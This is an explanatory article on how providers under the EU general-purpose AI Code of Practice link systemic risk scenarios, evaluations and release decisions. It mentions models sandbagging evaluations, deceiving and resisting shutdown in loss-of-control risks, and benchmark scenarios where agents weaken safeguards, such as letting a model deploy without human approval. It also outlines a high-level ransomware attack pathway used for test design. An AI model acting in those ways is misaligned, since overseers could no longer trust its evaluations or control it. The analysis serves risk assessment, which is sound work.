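# Model Reports under the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice: linking systemic risk scenarios, evaluations and release decisions

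## The EU rules behind the Model Report

A Model Report is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model tells the European Union's regulator what large-scale harm the model could do, how the developer tested for that harm, and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Developers write these reports under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The Model Report comes from the Safety and Security chapter (from here on "the Code"), which is only for the few companies with the most advanced models. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

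### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's working test, given in its published Q&A on the Act, is whether the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train.

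General-purpose AI models *with systemic risk* are a much smaller class. A model belongs to it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure above. The Commission can also designate a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

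Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. It can contest the classification with evidence that the model's capabilities fall short of the frontier. Evidence of good safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model still presents systemic risk, only at an acceptable level. The duties apply while the classification is in dispute. They also apply to providers of open-source models, who are exempt from some of the Act's lighter duties when their models pose no systemic risk.

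Under the Act, a risk is "systemic" if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, in practice through the many products that other companies build on one model. The European Commission has described systemic risk more simply as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Which models are the most advanced changes over time, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it. A provider whose model is above the threshold but well behind the best models of its day therefore has an argument for contesting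 its classification.

### The four duties of Article 55

The law underneath the Code is short. Under paragraph 1 of *Article 55*, a provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must do four things:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
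- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

None of those four duties requires a provider to write a Model Report or risk scenarios, set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, or explain a release decision to anyone. The only report they require is about incidents, after they happen. The nearest equivalent elsewhere in the Act is in *Article 53*, which, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation, and give it to the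 AI Office on request. The Code goes further and calls for a reasoned account that providers submit without being asked.

### Who wrote the Code, and what signing it does

The AI Office organised the drafting, and independent experts wrote the Code. Nearly a thousand people attended the opening meeting in the autumn of 2024, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on drafts over four rounds. The title page of the Safety and Security chapter names the nine chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and Yoshua Bengio. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, published their findings that the Code was adequate.

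A company signs the Code by returning a form from someone senior enough to bind it. It then becomes a Signatory and undertakes to follow the Code's ten Commitments and the Measures that spell them out. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many of the Measures depend on what is "appropriate", which the Code defines, in essence, as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Signatory first judges what is appropriate, and the AI Office may disagree.

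Signing the Code gives a provider a way to demonstrate compliance, but a weaker one than following a European harmonised standard. Article 55(2) sets out three ways for providers to show that they meet the four duties. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the Commission has requested from the EU's standards bodies, gets a "presumption of conformity". This means that the regulator starts by assuming that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard is published, a provider may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance". A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. When the Code came into use, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for these duties, so no provider could get the presumption.

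*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes itself as a guide for demonstrating compliance with the Act, and adds that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Code gives a Signatory a recognised way to make its case. But even if its Model Report contains every required item, the Commission could still find that the Signatory had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk.

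Some summaries wrongly make the Code sound like law. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on a widely used website about the Act, presents the Model Report as "mandatory". That is fair only in the sense that a Signatory has promised to write one. Breaking that promise does not in itself breach Article 55(1), but the Signatory can no longer point to its adherence to the Code on that matter and has to show compliance by other means, as a company that never signed would. A company outside the Code does not owe a Model Report, but the European Commission has written that it expects "proactive reporting" from every provider of a model with systemic risk, however the provider chooses to show compliance.

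### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation amends none of the articles between Article 50 and Article 56, so the definition of models with systemic risk and the four duties are unchanged. The change that matters for the Code is to Article 56(6), which covers how a code gets its official standing.

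Under the old wording, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then approve it by an implementing act, a formal legal decision that would give the code "general validity" in the EU. It was unclear what general validity would have meant for companies that had not signed, but the question no longer arises because the legislators deleted this power. The Commission now assesses codes itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. In recital 41 the legislators explain that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Article 55(2) already indicated that there was no such presumption, and the recital confirms it.

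Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the amendment removed the procedure for approving one. Recital 41 addresses this by explaining that providers should be able to rely on codes that have been assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), which is almost certainly a mistake for Article 55(2). These inconsistencies don't change what a Signatory has to put in a Model Report.

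### The timetable

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or access to a model. For the year in between, it promised to treat companies that had not yet implemented all of the Code as acting in good faith, and to focus on working-level technical discussions with them. Under Article 111, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

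The Digital Omnibus did not change these dates. Its postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to "high-risk AI systems", a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment software and AI inside regulated products. In the text of *Article 111* with the 2026 amendments marked, the paragraph on older general-purpose models is unchanged.

The August 2027 deadline can also apply to versions of a model launched long after the first one. Developers usually train a large base model in a single very expensive run, called pre-training, and then refine it over months or years into versions that they sell under new names. The European Commission treats all versions that the same provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model. Suppose a company released the first product of such a run in June 2025. If it launches another version from that run in late 2026, with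 a new name and much better test scores, that version is legally still the June 2025 model, and the company has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Commission acknowledges this consequence and adds that determining whether a release is a new model may require unpublished details of the training. An outsider who sees a launch and no sign of a Model Report therefore cannot conclude that the company is in breach.

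### The four specified systemic risks

Signatories have to look for systemic risks of many kinds, starting from the five broad types in the Act's definition: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. For most of these a Signatory may conclude, after a structured search, that its model poses no systemic risk. Four risks are exempt from that discretion. Samwald and colleagues call them the specified systemic risks, and every Signatory must carry them into its analysis:

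- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.** The model could enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers that keep malicious people from acquiring them.
- **Loss of control.** Humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The drafters list deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes.
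- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for instance by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, where the targets are large populations or decision-makers with a great deal at stake.

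Three of these risks concern what people could do with a model's help. Loss of control concerns the model's own behaviour as well as its abilities, and a developer doesn't learn much about that risk by testing what the model knows.

### The Framework and the Model Report

A Signatory produces two main documents. The first is the Safety and Security Framework, a standing document in which the company describes how it assesses and limits systemic risk across its models, when it will run lighter tests during development, who in the organisation is responsible, and what criteria it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Those criteria include "tiers" of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do, and the company outlines the safeguards each tier requires. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

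In the Model Report, a company applies its Framework to a particular model. For example, a Framework might prohibit selling a model that can give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon without certain protections. The company then has to describe in the Model Report what its tests showed about the model's ability to give such help, and justify its conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

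The Framework comes before the Model Report, which is a modest safeguard. A Signatory must have its Framework approved internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, so the criteria should exist before the decision they govern. The Signatory can revise the criteria, but it must explain what changed and why in a changelog, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the revised Framework within five business days of internal approval. The AI Office could therefore see that a Signatory had loosened its criteria shortly before a launch, but the Signatory would not need the AI Office's consent to do so.

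### The chain in outline

The steps from a possible harm to a finished report are spread over several Commitments, and Samwald and colleagues note that parts of the analysis may overlap or need repeating. If a Signatory finds a risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and go back to the beginning before it proceeds. In their simplest order the steps are these:

1. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model, under Measure 2.1.
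2. Write scenarios in which each risk might materialise, under Measure 2.2.
3. Evaluate the model and work out the pathways to harm, under Measures 3.2 and 3.3.
4. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, under Measure 3.4.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether to proceed, under Commitment 4.
6. Report the results and the reasons to the AI Office, under Commitment 7.
7. Update the report when the reasons no longer hold, or when a periodic update falls due, under Measure 7.6.

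## How a provider sets out systemic risk scenarios

A Signatory must identify a systemic risk before it can write a scenario for it. Measure 2.1 provides four specified systemic risks (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and a procedure for finding any others that stem from the model.

### Finding the risks

The Signatory first compiles a long list of risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic, working from the five broad types in the Act's definition. It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1 of the Code, which include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It must also take into account what it knows about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and more general evidence such as research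 literature and expert interviews. Finally, it must consider relevant information that the AI Office or the Act's panel of scientific experts has published or sent to it.

Next, the Signatory analyses the nature and sources of each listed risk. Appendix 1.2 describes the nature of a risk using the Act's three conditions and six "contributing characteristics". The six cover risks that grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, are very hard to reverse, or could allow a few people to cause disproportionate harm. There is no scoring rule, so each Signatory decides how to weigh these.

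The list of sources is longer, with 37 entries. Fourteen are capabilities, such as planning over long periods or evading human oversight. Ten are propensities, meaning things that a model tends to do, such as colluding with other AI systems or making up facts. The other thirteen mostly concern the model's circumstances: which tools it can use, how many people use it, how easily someone could steal it. Campos, in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), said that no other taxonomy of this kind had been as good. (Campos founded SaferAI, a risk-management organisation whose research comes up repeatedly below.)

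Finally, the Signatory keeps the risks that it judges to be systemic, and it has wide discretion in making that judgement. For example, a biased hiring model that thousands of employers rely on could clearly affect fundamental rights at scale. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also reject job applicants unfairly. A Signatory could exclude the risk on that ground alone and still have followed every step of the procedure.

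### A Measure of one sentence

The Signatory then writes scenarios for each risk it has retained and for the four specified risks. Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires the scenarios to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", which adds almost nothing to the term.

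The Code's definition of a systemic risk scenario does not require a Signatory to name an attacker, a victim, a route to the harm or the size of the harm. Both "a criminal gang uses the model to attack a company" and a forty-page study of one gang, one type of company and one method of attack fit the definition. Only the requirement that scenarios be "appropriate" distinguishes between them, and "appropriate" means roughly whatever is needed to assess the risk properly.

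Two appendices make a scenario with very little detail hard to use, though. Under Appendix 3.2, a Signatory that tests its model has to match the "elicitation" abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario. Elicitation is the technical work of getting the most out of a model, for instance by giving it better tools or training it further, and a state intelligence service can do much more of it than a teenager can. The Signatory can't match the abilities of an actor it has not identified, so for misuse risks the appendix indirectly requires it to identify the actor.

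However, Appendix 2.2 lets a Signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, and so skip some of the work, provided that it foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. Vague scenarios make that condition easier to meet. If the old scenario was only that a gang attacks a company, a new model that is far better at hacking still fits it. The same appendix limits this problem by also requiring that the new model not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks.

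### Turning a scenario into a pathway

Measure 3.3, on systemic risk modelling, covers much of what Measure 2.2 leaves out. Samwald and colleagues define this modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Many people call it threat modelling, a term the drafters avoided because it has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. The Signatory must build on its scenarios and use what it has learned from identifying and analysing the risk, including from its tests. In practice the work is iterative, because the Signatory can use the pathways to decide what to test and then use the results to correct the pathways.

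The methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond "best practice". Best practice is what providers of these models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A Signatory therefore can't justify a crude risk model by showing that its competitors use similar ones.

A small example shows what modelling adds. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyber-attack, one of them ransomware against a small business. As a bare scenario this might read: "A criminal gang uses the model to hold a small company to ransom." To turn such scenarios into steps, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into fourteen "tactics". Here is a simplified pathway of that kind, with a test that a developer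 could run at each step:

1. **Break in.** The gang exploits a flaw in a web application that the company has exposed to the internet. The developer can give the model a copy of a flawed application and see whether it gets in.
2. **Spread.** From the first machine, the gang gains administrator rights and reaches the file servers. The developer can build a practice network and measure how far the model gets.
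3. **Steal.** The gang finds customer records and copies them out without anyone noticing. The developer can repeat the exercise with monitoring software switched on.
4. **Lock.** The gang encrypts the company's files. The developer can check, on an isolated machine, whether the model produces software that does this reliably.
5. **Extort.** The gang demands money to unlock the files and more money not to publish them. The developer can have the model negotiate with people who play the victim.

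The attack fails if any step fails, which affects how to interpret a test of a single step. Suppose the gang has a 50% chance of completing each of the five steps once it has completed the one before (these numbers are invented). Its chance of completing the attack is 0.5^5, or about 3%. A model that raises only the first step to 90% brings the total to about 6%, while a model that raises every step to 90% brings it to 59%. A developer who tested only the first step, breaking in, would see the same score for both models.

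Measure 3.3 requires a Signatory to specify pathways, but it does not set how finely the Signatory must divide them or require each step to be testable. Those demands come from the research literature, and they bind a Signatory only to the extent that the literature counts as the state of the art.

### What the modelling methods involve

SaferAI's researchers have done much of the recent work on risk modelling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as two activities that belong together: laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the outcome is. The Code splits these between Measures 3.3 and 3.4. Touzet and colleagues would warn against treating them separately, because estimates made without a causal account tend to cover whatever is easy to measure.

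They also describe older tools that a developer could borrow. A fault tree traces a bad outcome back to everything that could cause it, while an event tree traces a single failure forward to what could follow. Nuclear engineers have used such methods for decades. In AI, Touzet and colleagues found the practice "still in its infancy". Published scenarios mostly covered a single field, such as cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and seldom traced the full path from hazard to harm. Published risk estimates mostly measured only what a model can do, which is a source of risk rather than a risk itself.

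The most detailed recipe comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The analyst first chooses scenarios by combining types of actor, target and attack. For cyber-attacks this gave 560 combinations, which the team cut down by asking which had happened before, which were realistic, and where AI would help most. (A hobbyist doesn't usually attack a well-guarded military network.) The analyst then models each remaining scenario as a product of four factors:

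expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The team uses crime statistics and past cases to estimate each factor for a world without AI. For each factor, it then picks a relevant benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and asks experts questions such as how likely the attackers would be to succeed at a given step if a particular task were the hardest that a model could solve. The experts answer with a range, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer simulation combines the ranges into an estimate for the whole scenario.

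It is hard to decide how finely to divide an attack into steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But an expert who judges the whole attack at once makes some allowance for routes that nobody has listed, and a fixed series of steps removes it. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could happen.

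As a check, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, that it sent to one reviewer, a cybersecurity expert. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer, in the field with the best data.

### How far anyone has applied them

The nine cyber models are the main application so far, and most of their numbers come from language models. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the team experimented with language models simulating experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time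 than without it. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The tests also did not cover social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over access. The team relied on two benchmarks, both made up of hacking tasks, so the experts had to extrapolate from a model's hacking skill for steps that involve social engineering. The method also needs benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered, but scores on one of the two, Cybench, rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both 2025 models. A Signatory that ties its pathways to particular benchmarks will have to keep replacing those benchmarks.

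Providers have less work to draw on for risks other than cyber-attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies risk modelling to the misuse of biology. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) takes a lighter approach to all four specified risks. It links 19 public benchmarks to particular harms, and those harms to the four risks, because the legal categories are broad and each benchmark measures something narrow. Such a mapping shows which tests are relevant to each risk, but not how the harm would occur.

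Loss of control is the hardest case. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that the step-by-step quantitative method fails at every stage when applied to it. There is no established way to divide a loss of control into measurable steps. No catastrophic case has occurred, so there is no past frequency to start from. Tests of a model's propensities are still too immature to supply reliable inputs. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues had hoped to cover loss of control along with the other three specified risks, but they tested the method extensively only on cyber-attacks.

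Carlucci and colleagues have the stronger argument about numbers for now. But their argument does not excuse a Signatory from describing pathways, and they recommend other tools for that. One is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which the analyst maps who is supposed to control what and then asks how each act of control could go wrong. For example, a company might use an AI agent to edit its software. The monitoring works and the staff have the authority to stop the agent, but they still lose control because the alert reaches them after the harmful change has gone live. A fault tree would tend to miss this because no part has failed. Measure 3.3 is broad enough to allow such an analysis, which for loss of control probably requires more of a Signatory than a chain of invented probabilities would.

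### Whether providers choose their own exam

The main legal objection is that companies define the risks on which the regulator then judges them. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that EU legislators left the meaning of "systemic risk" to be settled in a drafting process in which developers took part. The developers then apply the result to their own models. Carey expects them to favour risks that they can quantify and model technically.

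This discretion matters most in the choice of scenarios. Google DeepMind's threshold for CBRN risk, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, depends on how much a model helps attackers with low to medium resources "in reference scenarios". Whoever picks those scenarios therefore has a large influence on whether a model crosses the threshold. Outsiders have rarely been able to challenge the choice. Campos observed in August 2025 that companies almost never published the scenarios behind their thresholds, even as a ten-line description of a single example. The exception was Meta, which had declined to sign the Code.

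Part of the drafters' answer is that every Signatory must include the four specified risks. Campos expected this to end the "cherry picking" by which one company tested for persuasion and another didn't. The rest is in recital (i), drafted by Samwald and colleagues, in which Signatories recognise that every Commitment and Measure must serve the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and that "purposive interpretation" is especially important because AI develops so fast. Suppose a Signatory wrote only scenarios in which its model was bound to look harmless, such as ones with attackers too clumsy to get much out of any model. These would not be the appropriate scenarios that Measure 2.2 requires, because nobody could learn anything about the risk from them.

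That reply is a sound reading of the text, but in practice someone at the AI Office has to notice that a scenario is missing, which is much harder than criticising one that the provider has written down. This is easier if the AI Office has scenarios of its own, and it is buying some. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported a tender worth 9 million euros for technical help with assessing systemic risks, including all four specified ones. SecureBio (2026), which develops tests of biological threats, announced in February 2026 that it belonged to the winning consortium for CBRN risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks for the risk scenarios it identifies, and assessments of frontier models.

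If the AI Office passes such a threat model on, a Signatory has to take it into account when identifying risks under Measure 2.1 and when modelling them under Measure 3.3. The Signatory does not have to adopt the threat model, but it would need a reason for leaving it out. SaferAI is also in the consortium, so its methods may well influence what the AI Office comes to regard as the state of the art.

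### Whether the four risks leave out too much

Three of the four specified risks concern security in some form, and critics think the Code gives too little weight to everyday harms to people's rights. Carey points to a draft that listed risks to fundamental rights only as something companies could choose to consider. The final text is somewhat stronger. Risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types from which every Signatory must compile its list of risks, discrimination and privacy are among the examples it must draw on, and discriminatory bias is listed as a source of risk. Harmful manipulation also covers the exploitation of people on the basis of protected characteristics. A Signatory must therefore consider these harms, but it may still conclude that none of them is systemic.

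Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the problem to the Act. They see no good reason why large-scale discrimination or mass "hallucination" (confident false output) should count as systemic only when it is specific to the most advanced models. In finance, where the idea of systemic risk comes from, the danger comes from how institutions interact. By analogy, if hundreds of companies build on one biased model, the same bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once, however advanced the model is.

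This criticism applies more strongly to the Act than to the Code, whose drafters had to work within the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under recital (i), doubts about how to read Appendix 1 are resolved by reference to that definition and to the probability and severity of harm. Purposive interpretation can justify treating a severe risk as systemic in a doubtful case, but it can't remove any of the Act's conditions. The Act covers biased recruitment software separately, in its postponed rules on high-risk AI systems.

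Even a Signatory that wanted to include such harms would struggle to model them. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper does not claim to cover diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, and gives labour market disruption as an example. Slow damage to public debate or to equal treatment looks similar because it has no attacker, single event or obvious first step. One of the AI Office's contracts may help. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) announces work on modelling and evaluating "sociotechnical" risks, those that arise from how people and institutions use the technology.

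### Scenarios for agents

Scenarios in the Code describe risks that stem from a model. But companies increasingly use models as agents, which take long series of actions with tools and little supervision, and the danger may depend as much on the set-up as on the model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when the model is used in a particular agent design, with particular tools and in a particular environment. Hacker and colleagues add risks from interactions among many agents, which no study of a single model would reveal.

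The drafters anticipated some of this. Signatories recognise in recital (b) that their assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system around the model, the other software it may work with and the computing power it can use. The sources of risk in Appendix 1.3 include autonomous operation, the use of tools, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves credit the Code with covering sources of risk that closely match the problems agents pose.

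Providers can also write scenarios for agents. The benchmark *Boiling the Frog* (2026) turns three of the specified risks (all but harmful manipulation) into office tasks in which an agent could weaken a safeguard. In a loss-of-control scenario, a user might ask the agent to change a configuration file so that a model can go into service without human approval. In a CBRN scenario, the agent might edit a review procedure so that it no longer flags restricted biological agents. These scenarios are more specific than Measure 2.2 requires, and a provider could write similar ones for its own products.

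The words "reasonably foreseeable" set the limit. A developer that sells its own coding agent knows what tools the agent has and who uses it, but not what tools or users an agent will have if someone else builds it next year from the developer's model, two rival models and a company's payroll system. For such cases, the Signatory has to rely on monitoring its model after release and updating its Model Report when how others build on the model has materially changed.

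## How evaluations are matched to the scenarios

After writing its scenarios, a Signatory tests the model, but the Code does not require a test for each scenario. Measure 3.2, the main rule on model evaluations, does not mention scenarios. The direct connection between evaluations and scenarios is in Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, and the rules on risk modelling contain an indirect one.

### What Measure 3.2 requires

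Measure 3.2 requires a Signatory to run evaluations that are at least state of the art to assess the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. (Affordances are what a model's set-up allows it to do, such as browse the web or run code.) The methods must be appropriate for the model and the systemic risk. This requirement is loose because a systemic risk covers far more than any one scenario. The ransomware attack in the previous section, for example, is one of hundreds of ways in which the risk of cyber offence could materialise. A Signatory could meet the wording of Measure 3.2 with hacking exercises that suit cyber offence in general but have little to do with the attacks in its own scenarios.

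Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of evaluation methods. The two cheapest are benchmarks and sets of questions with known answers. In a task-based evaluation, the model has to complete a task, such as breaking into a practice machine. In red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. A human uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait, such as deceiving users, to study that trait. The last two are simulations and proxy evaluations, which stand in for tests that would involve classified material.

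The choice of evaluation method can determine the conclusion. In a scenario where a novice tries to make a dangerous pathogen, language models' strong performance on biology benchmarks suggests that they could help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an uplift study with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from the models of the time made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The trial is much closer to the scenario than a benchmark is, but it is slower and more expensive, and its result applies only to models from mid-2025.

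Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and abilities. This is a good reason not to tie every test to a scenario, because a developer that tested only its own scenarios would miss dangers it had not imagined. A Signatory must also design its tests using the kind of general evidence it used to identify its risks. If incident records show that ransomware gangs mostly get in with stolen passwords, that should influence the tests even if the scenario describes a different way in.

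### Elicitation, the direct link

Under Appendix 3.2, a Signatory must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out what the model can do, and deception by the model during the test. Such deception includes "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse than it could.

The appendix requires the Signatory, at a minimum, to match the abilities of the scenario's misuse actors and the context in which it expects people to use the model. Matching the context can mean giving the model the same tools and "scaffolding" (software around a model that lets it plan, keep notes and act in steps). The context includes products that the Signatory is planning or considering. It also includes products that the Signatory knows others have built on similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model.

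In the ransomware scenario, suppose the gang is five competent programmers with 20,000 euros to spend. They could build a decent hacking agent around the model, pay for a lot of computing time and try many ways of getting past the model's refusals. The developer has to test the model with an agent at least as good as theirs. If the developer only typed hacking questions into a chat window, the test would measure the danger from a much weaker gang.

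The Code describes the attackers a model must be protected from to prevent its theft, but not the attackers in misuse scenarios. In their glossary, Samwald and colleagues describe "non-state external threats" as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on an operation, and who have their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. If a misuse scenario described its attackers in this way, testers could match their skills and resources.

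Signatories have a general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which must at least match that of the attacker in the scenario. They therefore can't lower the standard by writing scenarios about incompetent attackers.

But the rule has two gaps. First, it covers how hard testers push the model but not what they ask it to do. A developer could match the gang's elicitation abilities by giving its model excellent scaffolding and unlimited attempts, yet test it only on a multiple-choice quiz about network security, which would reveal very little about ransomware. Second, loss of control scenarios may have no misuse actor to match. The Signatory must still match the expected use context and guard against sandbagging, but neither duty refers to the scenario. The direct link between scenario and evaluation is therefore strongest for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and deliberate manipulation, and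 largely absent for loss of control, the hardest risk to test.

### Risk modelling, the indirect link

Risk modelling under Measure 3.3 draws on both the scenarios and the evaluation results, so a Signatory has to analyse them together, even if different teams produced them for different reasons. For instance, a Signatory that lists its test results beside the five steps of the ransomware attack might find that it has good evidence about breaking in but none about negotiating a ransom.

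Measure 3.3 does not oblige the Signatory to run the missing test. It could instead use crime statistics, the judgement of negotiators who have dealt with gangs, or an assumption. This is often sensible, since some steps barely depend on the model and others would be unethical or illegal to test realistically. Leaving out the test would be harder to defend if the attack's success depended on the untested step. The Signatory's methods have to be appropriate for assessing the risk, and it could hardly claim that they were just because each test it did run was well made.

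### The Taskforce meeting of March 2026

The AI Office has stated the link between evaluations and risk scenarios more plainly than the Code does. It meets Signatories in the Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to implement the Code. According to the Commission's account of the meeting on 27 March 2026, evaluations should target relevant risk scenarios. At the same meeting, Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, sorted scenarios of harmful manipulation by context of exposure, the setting in which the manipulation reaches people.

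The choice of test depends heavily on context. Someone might be manipulated over weeks of private conversation with a chatbot, or by reading a few posts that a campaigner generated with a model and put on social media. A developer would learn little about either risk from a single score for "persuasiveness". To test for the first, it has to have people talk to the model. To test for the second, it can show people finished posts, and the model's skill at conversation hardly matters.

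Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind took a similar approach in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They studied interactions between an AI model and 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The interactions concerned public policy, finance or health. This design lets a developer check whether a result from one setting holds in another. The finance results would be relevant to a Signatory whose scenario involved investment fraud in Europe, but the Signatory would have to argue that people in France or Poland respond as people in the three tested countries do.

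The statement from the March meeting is not binding, because an account of a meeting does not add a Measure to the Code. In recital (i), Signatories recognise that the Safety and Security chapter must be interpreted in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". The glossary does not define guidance, but a short report of a discussion is less likely to count as guidance than a formal guidance document.

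The statement still matters in practice, because Signatories now know one ground on which the AI Office is likely to find their evaluations inappropriate. A company that ran many general benchmarks but could not relate them to any of its scenarios would struggle to claim that it had misunderstood the requirement. The statement does not settle how closely a test must resemble a scenario. It also can't mean that every test must correspond to a scenario, because Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing too.

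CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that on 17 July 2026 the AI Office presented ways to analyse how people use a model after its release. This information can complement pre-release tests and can also show that a scenario was wrong. For example, if usage data showed that criminals used a model mainly to write convincing emails to accountants, a developer that had tested only the model's ability to exploit web applications would need new scenarios as well as new tests.

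### What makes a test good evidence

A Signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Appendix 3 requires the evaluations in that assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The lighter tests that the Signatory runs during development are exempt.

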